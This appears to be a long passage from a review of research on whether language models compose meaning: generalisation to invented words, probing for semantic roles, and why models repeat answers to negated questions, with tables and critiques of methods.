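The second experiment concerned adjectives such as "asleep". English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but avoid "the asleep cat", and they do the same with similar-sounding invented adjectives such as "asneld". Bonial and colleagues measured how often people and models put each kind of adjective before the noun. The table gives the difference between the two rates, so a high number means a strong tendency to avoid phrases like "the asleep cat".

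| | Container for contents, real words | Container for contents, invented words | Avoids "the asleep cat", real words | Avoids "the asneld cat", invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% | 72.5 | −10.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66% | 55% | 35.0 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 82% | 49% | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 74% | 53% | 27.5 | 7.5 |
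| People | – | 94% | 58.0 | 26.0 |

*Results for the models that chose between two sentences, as Bonial and colleagues report them. The last two columns are in percentage points.*

Every model in the table did worse with invented words. In the container experiment, where guessing would score 50%, only GPT-5.4 scored clearly above chance, since a model could get 60% of 60 pairs right by luck. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 dropped only from 87% to 85%, but Bonial and colleagues scored it by surprisal rather than by its choices. Even GPT-5.4's result doesn't prove that it understood the new nouns, because the two options also have different verbs and background sentences, which may explain part of its preference.

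The models' avoidance disappeared completely for the adjectives. Bonial and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as having a clear preference in the wrong direction, but ten points is four of 40 items, about one standard error. It's safer to say it had no preference. The models could classify the invented adjectives almost perfectly when asked which group they belonged to, but they didn't use this category when choosing a sentence.

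A third experiment tested the word order models chose with different verbs. People say "He pulled a trailer to me" but rarely "He pulled me a trailer", while "give" and "sell" allow both orders. Context sentences showed whether an invented verb meant something like "transport" or something like "sell". GPT-5.4's choices differed by 22.5 points between the two kinds of real verb and by 12.5 points between the two kinds of invented verb. For GPT-4o-mini, the differences were 30 and 22.5 points. Both models kept part of the pattern with invented verbs, perhaps because it follows from what the verbs mean, whereas the rule about "asleep" is an arbitrary convention.

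People's avoidance also weakened, from 58 points with real adjectives to 26 with invented ones. These figures come from an older experiment in which participants produced sentences, so they aren't strictly comparable with the models' choices. Still, familiarity with particular words supports people's judgements too.

### Memory and composition as a matter of degree

A system that only looked up stored combinations would fail on every new one, while a system that only applied rules would do equally well whatever words the sentence contained. Most of the models above are somewhere in between. Fares and colleagues' network got worse as more of the nouns were new. Peng, Uselis and colleagues found a similar gradient in models that match images with text (*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*). Accuracy fell steadily as the combinations in the test went from fully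 seen to fully unseen.

A model may get an intermediate score because it has learned a rule for some constructions and memorised examples of others, in which case it is wrong to ask whether it composes meanings in general. Or a single computation may weigh what the sentence means against what usually happens. The cereal story fits the second explanation better. BERT made the right inference when the swimmer was Mark, and presumably had the same information about the cereal, but its expectation of a person outweighed that information.

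Memorisation may even help a model learn rules. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better partly because they can memorise the rare training examples where a shortcut fails, which lets them abandon the shortcut.

How far a model generalises also depends on the training examples and the task. Models trained from scratch score close to zero on the kind of SCAN test that withholds "jump", but Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, brought standard networks to nearly perfect scores with simple changes to the mix of training examples. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare a COGS task that models generally solve with one that they all fail, and argue that the difference reflects properties of the tasks. A score near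 zero or near 100 therefore does not settle what a type of model can do.

People rely on plausibility too. Readers' first brain response is almost the same whether a waitress serves a customer or a customer serves a waitress, and Emura and Sugawara's participants made slightly more mistakes about implausible sentences than about plausible ones. This is reasonable, because most writing describes likely events and an odd sentence may contain a mistake. Relying on plausibility is therefore not in itself evidence that a model lacks compositional semantics. The important question is whether people and models can still follow a sentence that conflicts with their expectations. Given time, people usually do, as when they filled in different verbs for the waitress and the customer. BERT did not in the cereal example, although the story had made clear who was in the milk.

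## Is "who did what to whom" encoded inside the model?

When BERT named a person instead of the cereal that was winning the race, it may not have encoded who was swimming, or it may have encoded this and still given a person a higher probability. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers look for semantic roles in the model's activations, usually with a probe.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

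Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many sentences without changing its parameters.
2. Record the vector it computes for a word or a sentence at some layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict a label, such as "agent" or "patient", from some of these vectors.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on vectors from other sentences.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results, so it can find only information the vector holds fairly directly. Other probes are small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

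High accuracy can mean that the vector encodes the property, or that the probe worked it out from other information in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. If the vectors just listed the words of a sentence in order, such a probe could learn to find the agent, but we would learn nothing about the language model.

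Their remedy is the control task. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A language model can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo, a pretrained network slightly older than BERT.

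| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Hewitt and Liang's results.*

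The large neural probe did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. A probe reached 96.3% even on a network that had never learned to use context, because most words have the same part of speech in most sentences. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes with high selectivity, meaning those that do much better on real tags than on random ones. In their experiments, these were mostly linear probes.

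*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe. But the random labels have to match the shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could succeed by recognising how far along a chain of reasoning a vector came from, so that study assigned random labels to positions instead of words. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, although another test had suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task is always due to the probe alone.

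The obvious shortcut for identifying semantic roles is to memorise which nouns are usually agents. Researchers can prevent this by using sentences in which every noun is an agent as often as a patient.

### Roles and negation before BERT

*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that generates sentences along with labels for their meaning. The nouns all refer to people and the verbs suit any of them, so no noun is a more plausible agent than another. The same event, such as a professor helping a student, can appear in an active sentence, a passive one or a relative clause ("the student that the professor helped was sleeping").

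They tested encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. The classifier received the sentence vector and had to answer one of two questions:

- **Roles.** Is this noun the agent of this verb? For "professor" and "help", the answer is yes in all three structures.
- **Negation.** Is this verb negated? In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", "help" is negated and "sleep" isn't. The adverbs keep the classifier from simply checking which verb comes right after "not".

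They trained each classifier on 4,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. The role test used noun-verb combinations absent from training, and the negation test used new adverbs. As a further check, they included an encoder that averages word vectors, which should do no better than chance on either question unless the sentences contain accidental clues.

| Encoder | Noun and verb both present? | Noun before verb? | Noun is the agent? | Verb negated? |
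|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| SDAE (trained to rebuild sentences) | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, two directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent (trained on inference) | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50, as Ettinger and colleagues measured it. Skip-Thought learns by predicting the neighbouring sentences.*

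Three of the four real encoders were nearly perfect on negation, but none got more than 64% on roles. The classifier failed on roles even though its hidden layer was as large as its input, which by Hewitt and Liang's standards gave it plenty of capacity to learn the task itself. Trouble finding the noun and the verb can't be the only reason, since the classifier usually identified which came first. A classifier that treated any noun before the verb as the agent would get actives right and passives wrong, which may account for the few points above chance.

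InferSent did no better than the word average on semantic roles, although it was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which ought to require them. Its training data probably didn't require them, as Min and colleagues later found for BERT.

The negation scores are less impressive than they look. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders link "not" to the next verb, however many adverbs come between. That rule gives the right answer for all the examples they describe, but not for "Ana did not, as Ben had hoped, resign", where the next verb is "hoped". The two-directional Skip-Thought model fits their explanation, because half of its vector comes from reading the sentence backwards, where the verb comes before "not".

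### Reading plausibility from the verb

Lee and colleagues probed transformers instead, using the sentences about waitresses and customers. Their surprisal results came from the models' final output, so they also checked whether earlier layers held information that the output didn't show. At each layer of four models, they trained a linear probe to predict from the verb's vector whether the verb was plausible in its sentence. They kept the plausible and implausible versions of each sentence together in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe couldn't match a verb in one set to its counterpart in the other.

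When the verb's form differed, as in "devoured" and "devouring", the probes were almost perfect in every model. This is hardly evidence that the models encode roles, since a probe only has to recognise the ending. The swapped sentences are a better test, because the verb is the same in both versions. On these, the probes barely beat chance for the smallest GPT-2 but reached about 70% for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and 80% to 90% for RoBERTa-large. In RoBERTa-large, accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% in the last layers, so some of the information may be lost before the model makes its prediction.

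Even 90% probe accuracy doesn't show that RoBERTa assigns roles. The probe could be detecting that "waitress served" is a more familiar word pair than "customer served", the objection Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci made to Ettinger's test.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the models had confused the two nouns. They studied the smallest GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, and in each model picked the attention head that put the most weight on the subject when processing the verb. GPT-2's head gave the subject a weight of 0.53 in both the plausible and the implausible swapped sentences, and gave the object 0.18 in the plausible ones and 0.19 in the implausible ones. RoBERTa's head gave the subject about 0.7 and the object about 0.06 in both kinds of sentence.

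These weights are weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' view that the models encode the roles but make little use of them at the verb. Lee and colleagues chose the heads for attending to the subject, so high weights on the subject are partly guaranteed. In "which customer the waitress served", the subject is also the word just before the verb, so a head that always attends to the previous word would produce the same numbers without distinguishing subjects from objects. Testing sentences in which the agent's position varies could rule this out.

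### The lawyer who saved the author

Denning and colleagues used such sentences, and chose events that either participant could plausibly cause. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which range from about 110 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained only to predict words.

Their first experiment used 94 base sentences, each with four variants. They took one vector from each sentence. In BERT, it was the vector for the special marker at the start of the input. In the other models, it was the vector for the full stop, the only token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

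| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Rank in all four models | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Opposite | 1 (most similar) | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2 | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Opposite | 4 | Low |

In all four models, the sentence with the opposite roles was closer to the original than the passive with the same roles. The 117 people whose ratings Denning and colleagues analysed found the passive more similar. They rated it about as similar to the original as the version with synonyms, and they rated the sentence with the opposite roles no more similar than the one that differed in everything.

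Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' vectors more than roles do. But counting shared words would give the same ranking as the models. The swapped sentence contains exactly the same words as the original, the passive adds "was" and "by", and the versions with synonyms share little more than "the". An average of word vectors, which doesn't encode syntax, should rank the four sentences in much the same way. So this experiment shows that roles have little weight in the overall similarity, but it doesn't show that syntax outweighs them.

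People also presumably judged how similar the sentences were by their meaning, whereas cosine similarity depends on every number in the vector, including those that encode topic or style. A model could encode who saved whom in a few hundred of the vector's 4,096 numbers and still produce this result.

### Twelve ways to give somebody milk

The second experiment addresses this by searching for roles in any part of the vector. A simple set of actives and passives would have been too easy for a classifier. It could learn that two sentences mean the same if the nouns are in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". So Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving, each with 12 structures, including:

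- The man gave the woman the milk.
- It was the milk that the man gave to the woman.
- The woman was given the milk by the man.
- It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man.

Each structure also has a version in which the woman gives the milk to the man, which makes 1,200 sentences.

The researchers first repeated the similarity comparison with sentence pairs that differed in one, two or three syntactic features, such as active or passive voice. If a model's similarity scores reflect roles, then within each group, pairs with the same roles should score higher than pairs with opposite roles. BERT showed no difference. The other three models scored same-role pairs higher when the sentences differed in one feature, but not when they differed in two or three, where GPT-2 scored opposite-role pairs higher. People rated same-role pairs as more similar in all three groups.

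Then they trained linear classifiers to decide from the difference between two sentence vectors whether the sentences have the same roles or opposite ones. They trained each classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 ways of leaving out two. A classifier that had only learned cues specific to its training structures would fail on the new ones.

Most accuracies were below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two structures were left out, and was at chance or below in over a third of cases. The classifier seems to learn features of certain structures and apply them to others, whether or not they fit.

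### Could the classifier have found the roles?

The low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a linear classifier is badly suited to deciding whether two things match. Take two structures that the classifier hasn't seen. Let A₁ and A₂ be the vectors of the two sentences in which the man gives the milk, and B₁ and B₂ those in which the woman does. The classifier gives a pair the score

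score(x, y) = w · (x − y) + b

where w and b are what it has learned, and answers "same roles" if the score is above zero. If the first structure always comes first in the subtraction, the scores of the two pairs with the same roles add up to

w · (A₁ + B₁ − A₂ − B₂) + 2b

The scores of the two opposite-role pairs, (A₁, B₂) and (B₁, A₂), have the same sum as the scores of the two same-role pairs, (A₁, A₂) and (B₁, B₂). So the classifier can't score both same-role pairs above zero and both opposite-role pairs below it. It gets at most three of the four right, or 75%, however clearly the vectors encode the roles. Placing the two vectors side by side instead of subtracting them doesn't remove this limit.

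Some of the published scores are above 75%, so Denning and colleagues must have ordered the pairs differently, or the classifier wasn't strictly linear. Even so, comparing two sentences is harder for a linear classifier than naming the agent of one. Denning and colleagues mention that the roles might be present in a form that linear classifiers can't find, or in the vectors of other tokens.

### An attention head that favours agents

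They also looked at BERT's 144 attention heads. For each head, the classifier received only the attention weights between the main words, ten numbers per sentence, which left it little room to memorise. Several heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, got 79% on structures that weren't in the training data. Its score hardly depended on how much the two sentences differed in syntax.

In this head, the verb and the direct object both attended more to the agent than to the patient. Patients also attended more to agents than the reverse. This held for most of the 12 structures. For example, in "The woman was given the milk by the man", "given" puts more weight on "man" than on "woman", although "woman" is the subject and comes first. Unlike the heads that Lee and colleagues studied, this one can't be following the nearest noun or the grammatical subject.

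Denning and colleagues compare the 79% with a human figure of 70.3%, but the two numbers measure different abilities. The human figure is the share of participants who rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. Nobody had told them to look for roles, and the pairs came from different sets of sentences. If asked who gave the milk, they would surely have been right more than 70% of the time.

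The analysis covers only BERT because the other models' heads can't attend to later words, which made the same measurements impossible. The researchers did not test whether this head influences BERT's predictions, leaving that to future work.

### Reading sentences back from a full stop

Newer work finds much more information in the vector for the full stop. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to rebuild a sentence from that vector alone. They did this for seven models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The network made no errors on sentences like "The captain helped the baker" at any layer they examined.

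This network is much more flexible than an ordinary probe, but flexibility can't explain the result. "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" contain the same words, so a network that always gets the order right must be getting it from the vector. Flexibility does affect how to interpret the result, because if the whole sentence can be rebuilt from a vector, a good enough probe can also work out the roles itself, which is the concern Hewitt and Liang raised.

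Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found that simple linear probes can also accurately identify the subject, verb and object from the full stop's vector in Qwen3, OLMo 2 and GPT-OSS. All their sentences have the form "the actor will see the chef", so the subject is always the second word and always the agent. This result is compatible with that of Denning and colleagues because the tasks differ. Zhang and McCoy's probes identify one word at a time and are not tested on passives, while those of Denning and colleagues had to compare two sentences across unfamiliar structures.

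Reconstruction was less accurate for more varied sentences, including passives, but the network still reproduced most of them word for word. McCoy and colleagues then approximated the vectors with formulas that combine each word with either its position or its grammatical function. The formulas that used position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked better. The full stop's vector thus seems to record mainly word order, from which a later step could derive who did what.

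### Why presence doesn't show use

A model can hold information about roles without using it. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by its own weights, which may filter out the numbers a probe relied on. Information can also survive as a by-product, because a transformer receives every word and its position as input and nothing forces it to discard what it doesn't need.

The same goes for attention. The weights show where a head takes information from, but what the head passes on depends on the value vectors, and later layers may not use it.

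In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small GPT-style models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they could select the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" from a sentence. To see how much pretraining had contributed, they froze the network's layers, trained only the word vectors and a small classifier, and did the same with an untrained network for comparison.

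| Parameters (without word vectors) | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, F1 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained and frozen, F1 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained and fully fine-tuned, F1 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Change in F1 on agents after removing "agent neurons" | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |

Pretraining added 12 to 19 points, so the frozen layers hold something that helps find the participants in an event. The questions come from natural sentences, so some of that gain may come from knowing which events are plausible rather than from encoding roles. For the last row, the researchers identified neurons (single units inside the network) whose activity distinguished agents from other participants, set those neurons' weights to zero and then fine-tuned the model. Removing them made the two smallest models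 slightly worse but the two larger ones better, so the larger models did not need the neurons that most clearly marked the agent in order to find it.

Each of these changes comes from a single training run, and the scores on agents were low, with the largest model going from 9.6 to 24.0. Fine-tuning after the removal also lets a model learn other ways to do the task. But Griffiths and Musolesi also found, over five runs, that removing agent neurons did less harm in larger models in two other families, GPT-2 and Pythia.

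Better evidence that a model uses this information comes from changing it and observing the output. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-OSS to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and used their formulas to edit the model's vectors. They subtracted the part representing "polite" as a description of the object and added the part representing it as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective worked in 98% of cases, and the average over 31 kinds of edit, in language, arithmetic, logic and computer code, was about 90%. Edits that followed sentence structure succeeded, while those that followed only word order mostly failed.

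GPT-OSS evidently uses what it encodes about subjects and objects. But these are grammatical positions, and in a passive sentence the subject is the patient. To show that the model also uses what it encodes about semantic roles, researchers would have to edit its internal representations so that the man who gave the milk becomes the one who received it. The model would then have to name the woman when asked who gave the milk, in both active and passive sentences.

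## Why do larger models still repeat an answer that the question has negated?

BERT preferred "bird" to "tree" after "A robin is not a", and much larger models still make a similar mistake. A model that knows the capital of Spain will often answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT could be insensitive to negation. Newer studies measure how often this happens and try to find the cause inside the models.

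### Opposite questions, same answer

A wrong answer to a negated question is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may not know the fact. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, therefore ask both versions of each question. They call it negation blindness when a model answers the positive question correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated one. In their example, a passage describes how Jimi Hendrix set his guitar on fire at a festival in 1967. Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did not.

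*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind. The researchers took questions from six existing collections and used grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Two collections ask about facts, such as the capital of India. Two ask about invented people described in an accompanying text, as in "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" The last two ask about pictures, as in "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" GPT-5.6 Luna checked the negated questions and rejected 17% of them, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning. This left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

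Yoon and colleagues scored each pair in three steps:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly? If not, they dropped the pair.
2. Did the answer change when the question contained a negation?
3. If it changed, was the new answer the right kind of thing, such as a city?

| Model | Original question correct | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
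| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

*Per cent, averaged over the collections, as Yoon and colleagues measured it. Each column counts only the pairs that passed the previous step. Llama and OLMo skipped the pictures.*

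When a question was negated, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in about half of the cases where it had answered the original question correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always sensible.

Scores differ widely between the collections. Both commercial models did worst on one of the two collections about invented people, which supplied only 840 of the 105,048 pairs but makes up a sixth of each average. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna would average 51.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 65.3%. The models could not have read about these people in pretraining, so the low scores on this collection also show that repetition isn't limited to famous facts.

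A model can change its answer when the question is negated and still be wrong. If someone has two occupations, a model that names one for the original question and the other for the negated question would pass the test. Yoon and colleagues restricted one collection to questions with a single answer for this reason, but they don't describe such a rule for the others. The true rate of correct answers may therefore be a little lower than the rate in the table.

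Each model's rate also covers only the questions it got right, so the set of questions differs between models. This makes small differences in rate hard to interpret, including the slight lead of the largest Gemma 3 over Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, including its own. This is probably a minor problem, because it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 100 of 102 decisions about repetition on a sample of Gemma 3's answers.

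### Confident answers and favourite answers

Yoon and colleagues found that the higher the probability a model had given to its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer after a negation. This is surprising, since a model that is certain of an answer such as Madrid ought to be able to avoid it easily. They report this pattern only for the six open models, and its strength varied between them.

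They also found that, for each type of question, a model tends to give one particular answer to negated questions especially often. If this favoured answer is "Paris" for questions about capitals, it is right for "What is not the capital of Spain?" but wrong for the same question about France. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the original answer was not its favoured one, but in only 34.2% when it was. The same pattern appeared in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and collection that they could compare.

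### Could the models reason first?

Yoon and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason at length before answering. Such reasoning would make the task easier, because a model that first writes "the capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need another city" then only has to name a different city.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, give a reason to think that it would help. They test whether models can apply a stated meaning of "not" to sets of rules. For example, a set might have these four rules: a is true if b is true, b is true if c is not, c is true if d is not, and d is true if b is not. The last three rules contradict each other, so no assignment of true and false fits all four. Logicians read "not" in several ways in such a case. On one reading, a is undefined. On another, a counts as true only if it is true in at least one consistent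 assignment, so it does not count as true here. On a third, a counts as true if it is true in every consistent assignment, so it does count as true, because there are no consistent assignments in which it could be false.

Claude Sonnet 5 and a sibling of Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered correctly for all 120 rule sets under each of four precisely defined readings of "not", and their written reasoning applied each reading correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated about 40% of its answers to much simpler questions. Different prompts or settings could explain this, but nobody has run the two tests under the same conditions.

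The rates above describe two commercial models of 2026 and may not hold for the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, but nobody seems to have published results for them on these questions.

### Activation patching

To explain the repetition, researchers change a model's activations and see what happens to the answer. The usual method is activation patching:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in the negation, and save its activations.
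2. Run it again on one of the prompts, but at one chosen place, such as a single attention head, insert the activation saved from the other prompt.
3. Let the model finish its computation and compare the new output with the old one.

Researchers can copy an activation from the model's run on "What is the capital of Spain?" into its run on the negated question. If the model then answers "Madrid", the place where they inserted the activation carries some of the effect of "not". Unlike a probe, this tests whether the model uses the information. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) applied this method to the smallest GPT-2 and found that a small group of attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, strongly affected how the model responded to negation.

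An intervention rarely flips the answer completely, so researchers need a finer measure. A logit is the score a model gives to a vocabulary entry before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference between two words a and b is

Δ = logit(a) − logit(b)

and the probability of a is e^Δ times the probability of b. A difference of 1 makes a about 2.7 times as probable as b, and a difference of 5 about 148 times. For answers of several tokens, Yoon and colleagues use the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, which works in the same way. They then calculate how much of the effect of the negation an intervention removes:

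shift = (gap after "not" − gap after the intervention) / (gap after "not" − gap without "not")

Here the gap is the log-probability of the alternative ("Paris") minus that of the original answer ("Madrid"). Suppose the gap is −6 without "not" and +2 with "not". An intervention that lowers the gap from +2 to 0 has a shift of 2/8, or 25%.

### "Not gas" becomes "solid"

Zhejian Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause of such errors in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They wrote 162 questions, each in four formats, to make 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". They compared the logits of one correct and one incorrect answer, here "frog" and "dog", in six models with about 7 billion parameters and no training after pretraining.

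| Model | Positive prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Shift in the right direction | Negated prompts correct, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

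*Per cent, as Zhou and colleagues measured it.*

The models aren't guessing, even though their accuracy on a choice between two answers is about 50%. The third column of numbers shows that the negation moved the logit difference towards the right answer in over 95% of pairs. For example, a model might give "frog" 148 times the probability of "dog" in the positive sentence and 2.7 times in the negated one, so it responds strongly to "not" but still gets the answer wrong.

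Zhou and colleagues suspected that later attention heads add the familiar association between "amphibian" and "frog" back in. To test this, they restricted attention from a certain layer onwards so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, but these gains are somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on. The models still answered about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly, so the late layers can't be the whole explanation.

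The association seems to form early. Across checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then rose and levelled off. This would fit a model that learns which words go together before it learns what "not" does to them.

They then asked how models get the right answer, and distinguished two possibilities. In suppression, the model starts from animals in general and lowers the probability of amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps something like "mammal", which raises the probability of suitable answers.

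In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, early attention heads copy information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that word's vector whether it was negated. Around layer 14, other heads carry information about the phrase to the end of the prompt, and disabling attention there made accuracy drop sharply.

Zhou and colleagues studied what these middle heads contribute by converting their outputs directly into scores for words, as if they came from the last layer. "Solid" scored highly for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. A language model checked the ten highest-scoring words in each of several layers, and in more than 80% of the examples it found at least one related to the negated phrase, such as "not gas". Just over 30% of the examples showed evidence of suppression, meaning that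 words related to "gas", for instance, were among the lowest-scoring. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both suppress the original phrase and construct a meaning for the negated one, but mainly do the second.

The gap between 80% and 30% depends on the checker, though. The checker had many words to choose from and could accept one that only implied the negated phrase, such as "remaining" for "not biodegradable". The paper doesn't report how often the checker would have found such words in the positive prompts, which would show how many of the matches are accidental.

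### Less "Madrid", more "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues describe the process differently. They worked mainly with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and used only cases in which it successfully changed its answer in response to the negation. In these cases, the effect of "not" first reaches the words that set the type of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, it moves from these and other words to the end of the prompt, where the model selects its answer.

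Negating a question changes the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same way whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues averaged this change over many questions and subtracted the average from the vector at the end of a negated prompt. Gemma then returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Later layers therefore seem to receive the information that the question is negated, but not which answer to give instead.

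Three changes follow:

- Some attention heads pay less attention to words such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which raises the probability of cities in general.
- Certain neurons raise the probability of particular cities, such as "Paris". They favour similar candidates even when the original answer is different.

The third change would explain why the models have favourite answers and why these lead to errors on negated questions. If the neurons promote "Paris" whatever the question, they also promote it when the question is "What is not the capital of France?"

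Patching supports this account in part. Restoring five of the heads to their values from the original question undid 21.4% of the effect of the negation, and restoring 256 neurons undid 24.7%. Restoring random heads and neurons undid 2.1% and 0.1%, respectively. Restoring both sets together undid 35.2%, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

When Gemma repeats the negated answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In one important attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the answer. When Yoon and colleagues artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failed cases, Gemma still repeated its answer in 57.6% of them.

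They conclude that the correction is often too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. The evidence fits the weak correction better than the strong support. If strong support were the cause, the heads that retrieve "Madrid" should support it more in failures than in successes, even without a negation. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in the four models they measured. In three, the difference could be chance, and in the smallest Gemma 3 model it went the other way. The link between confidence and repetition therefore remains unexplained.

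Most of the evidence also comes from Gemma. In Llama 3.1, subtracting the average signal at the layer chosen for the main comparison left the rate of original answers unchanged at about 20%. In Qwen3.5, it raised the rate only from 1.1% to 11.6%. Other interventions did affect these models, though in some cases less than they affected Gemma.

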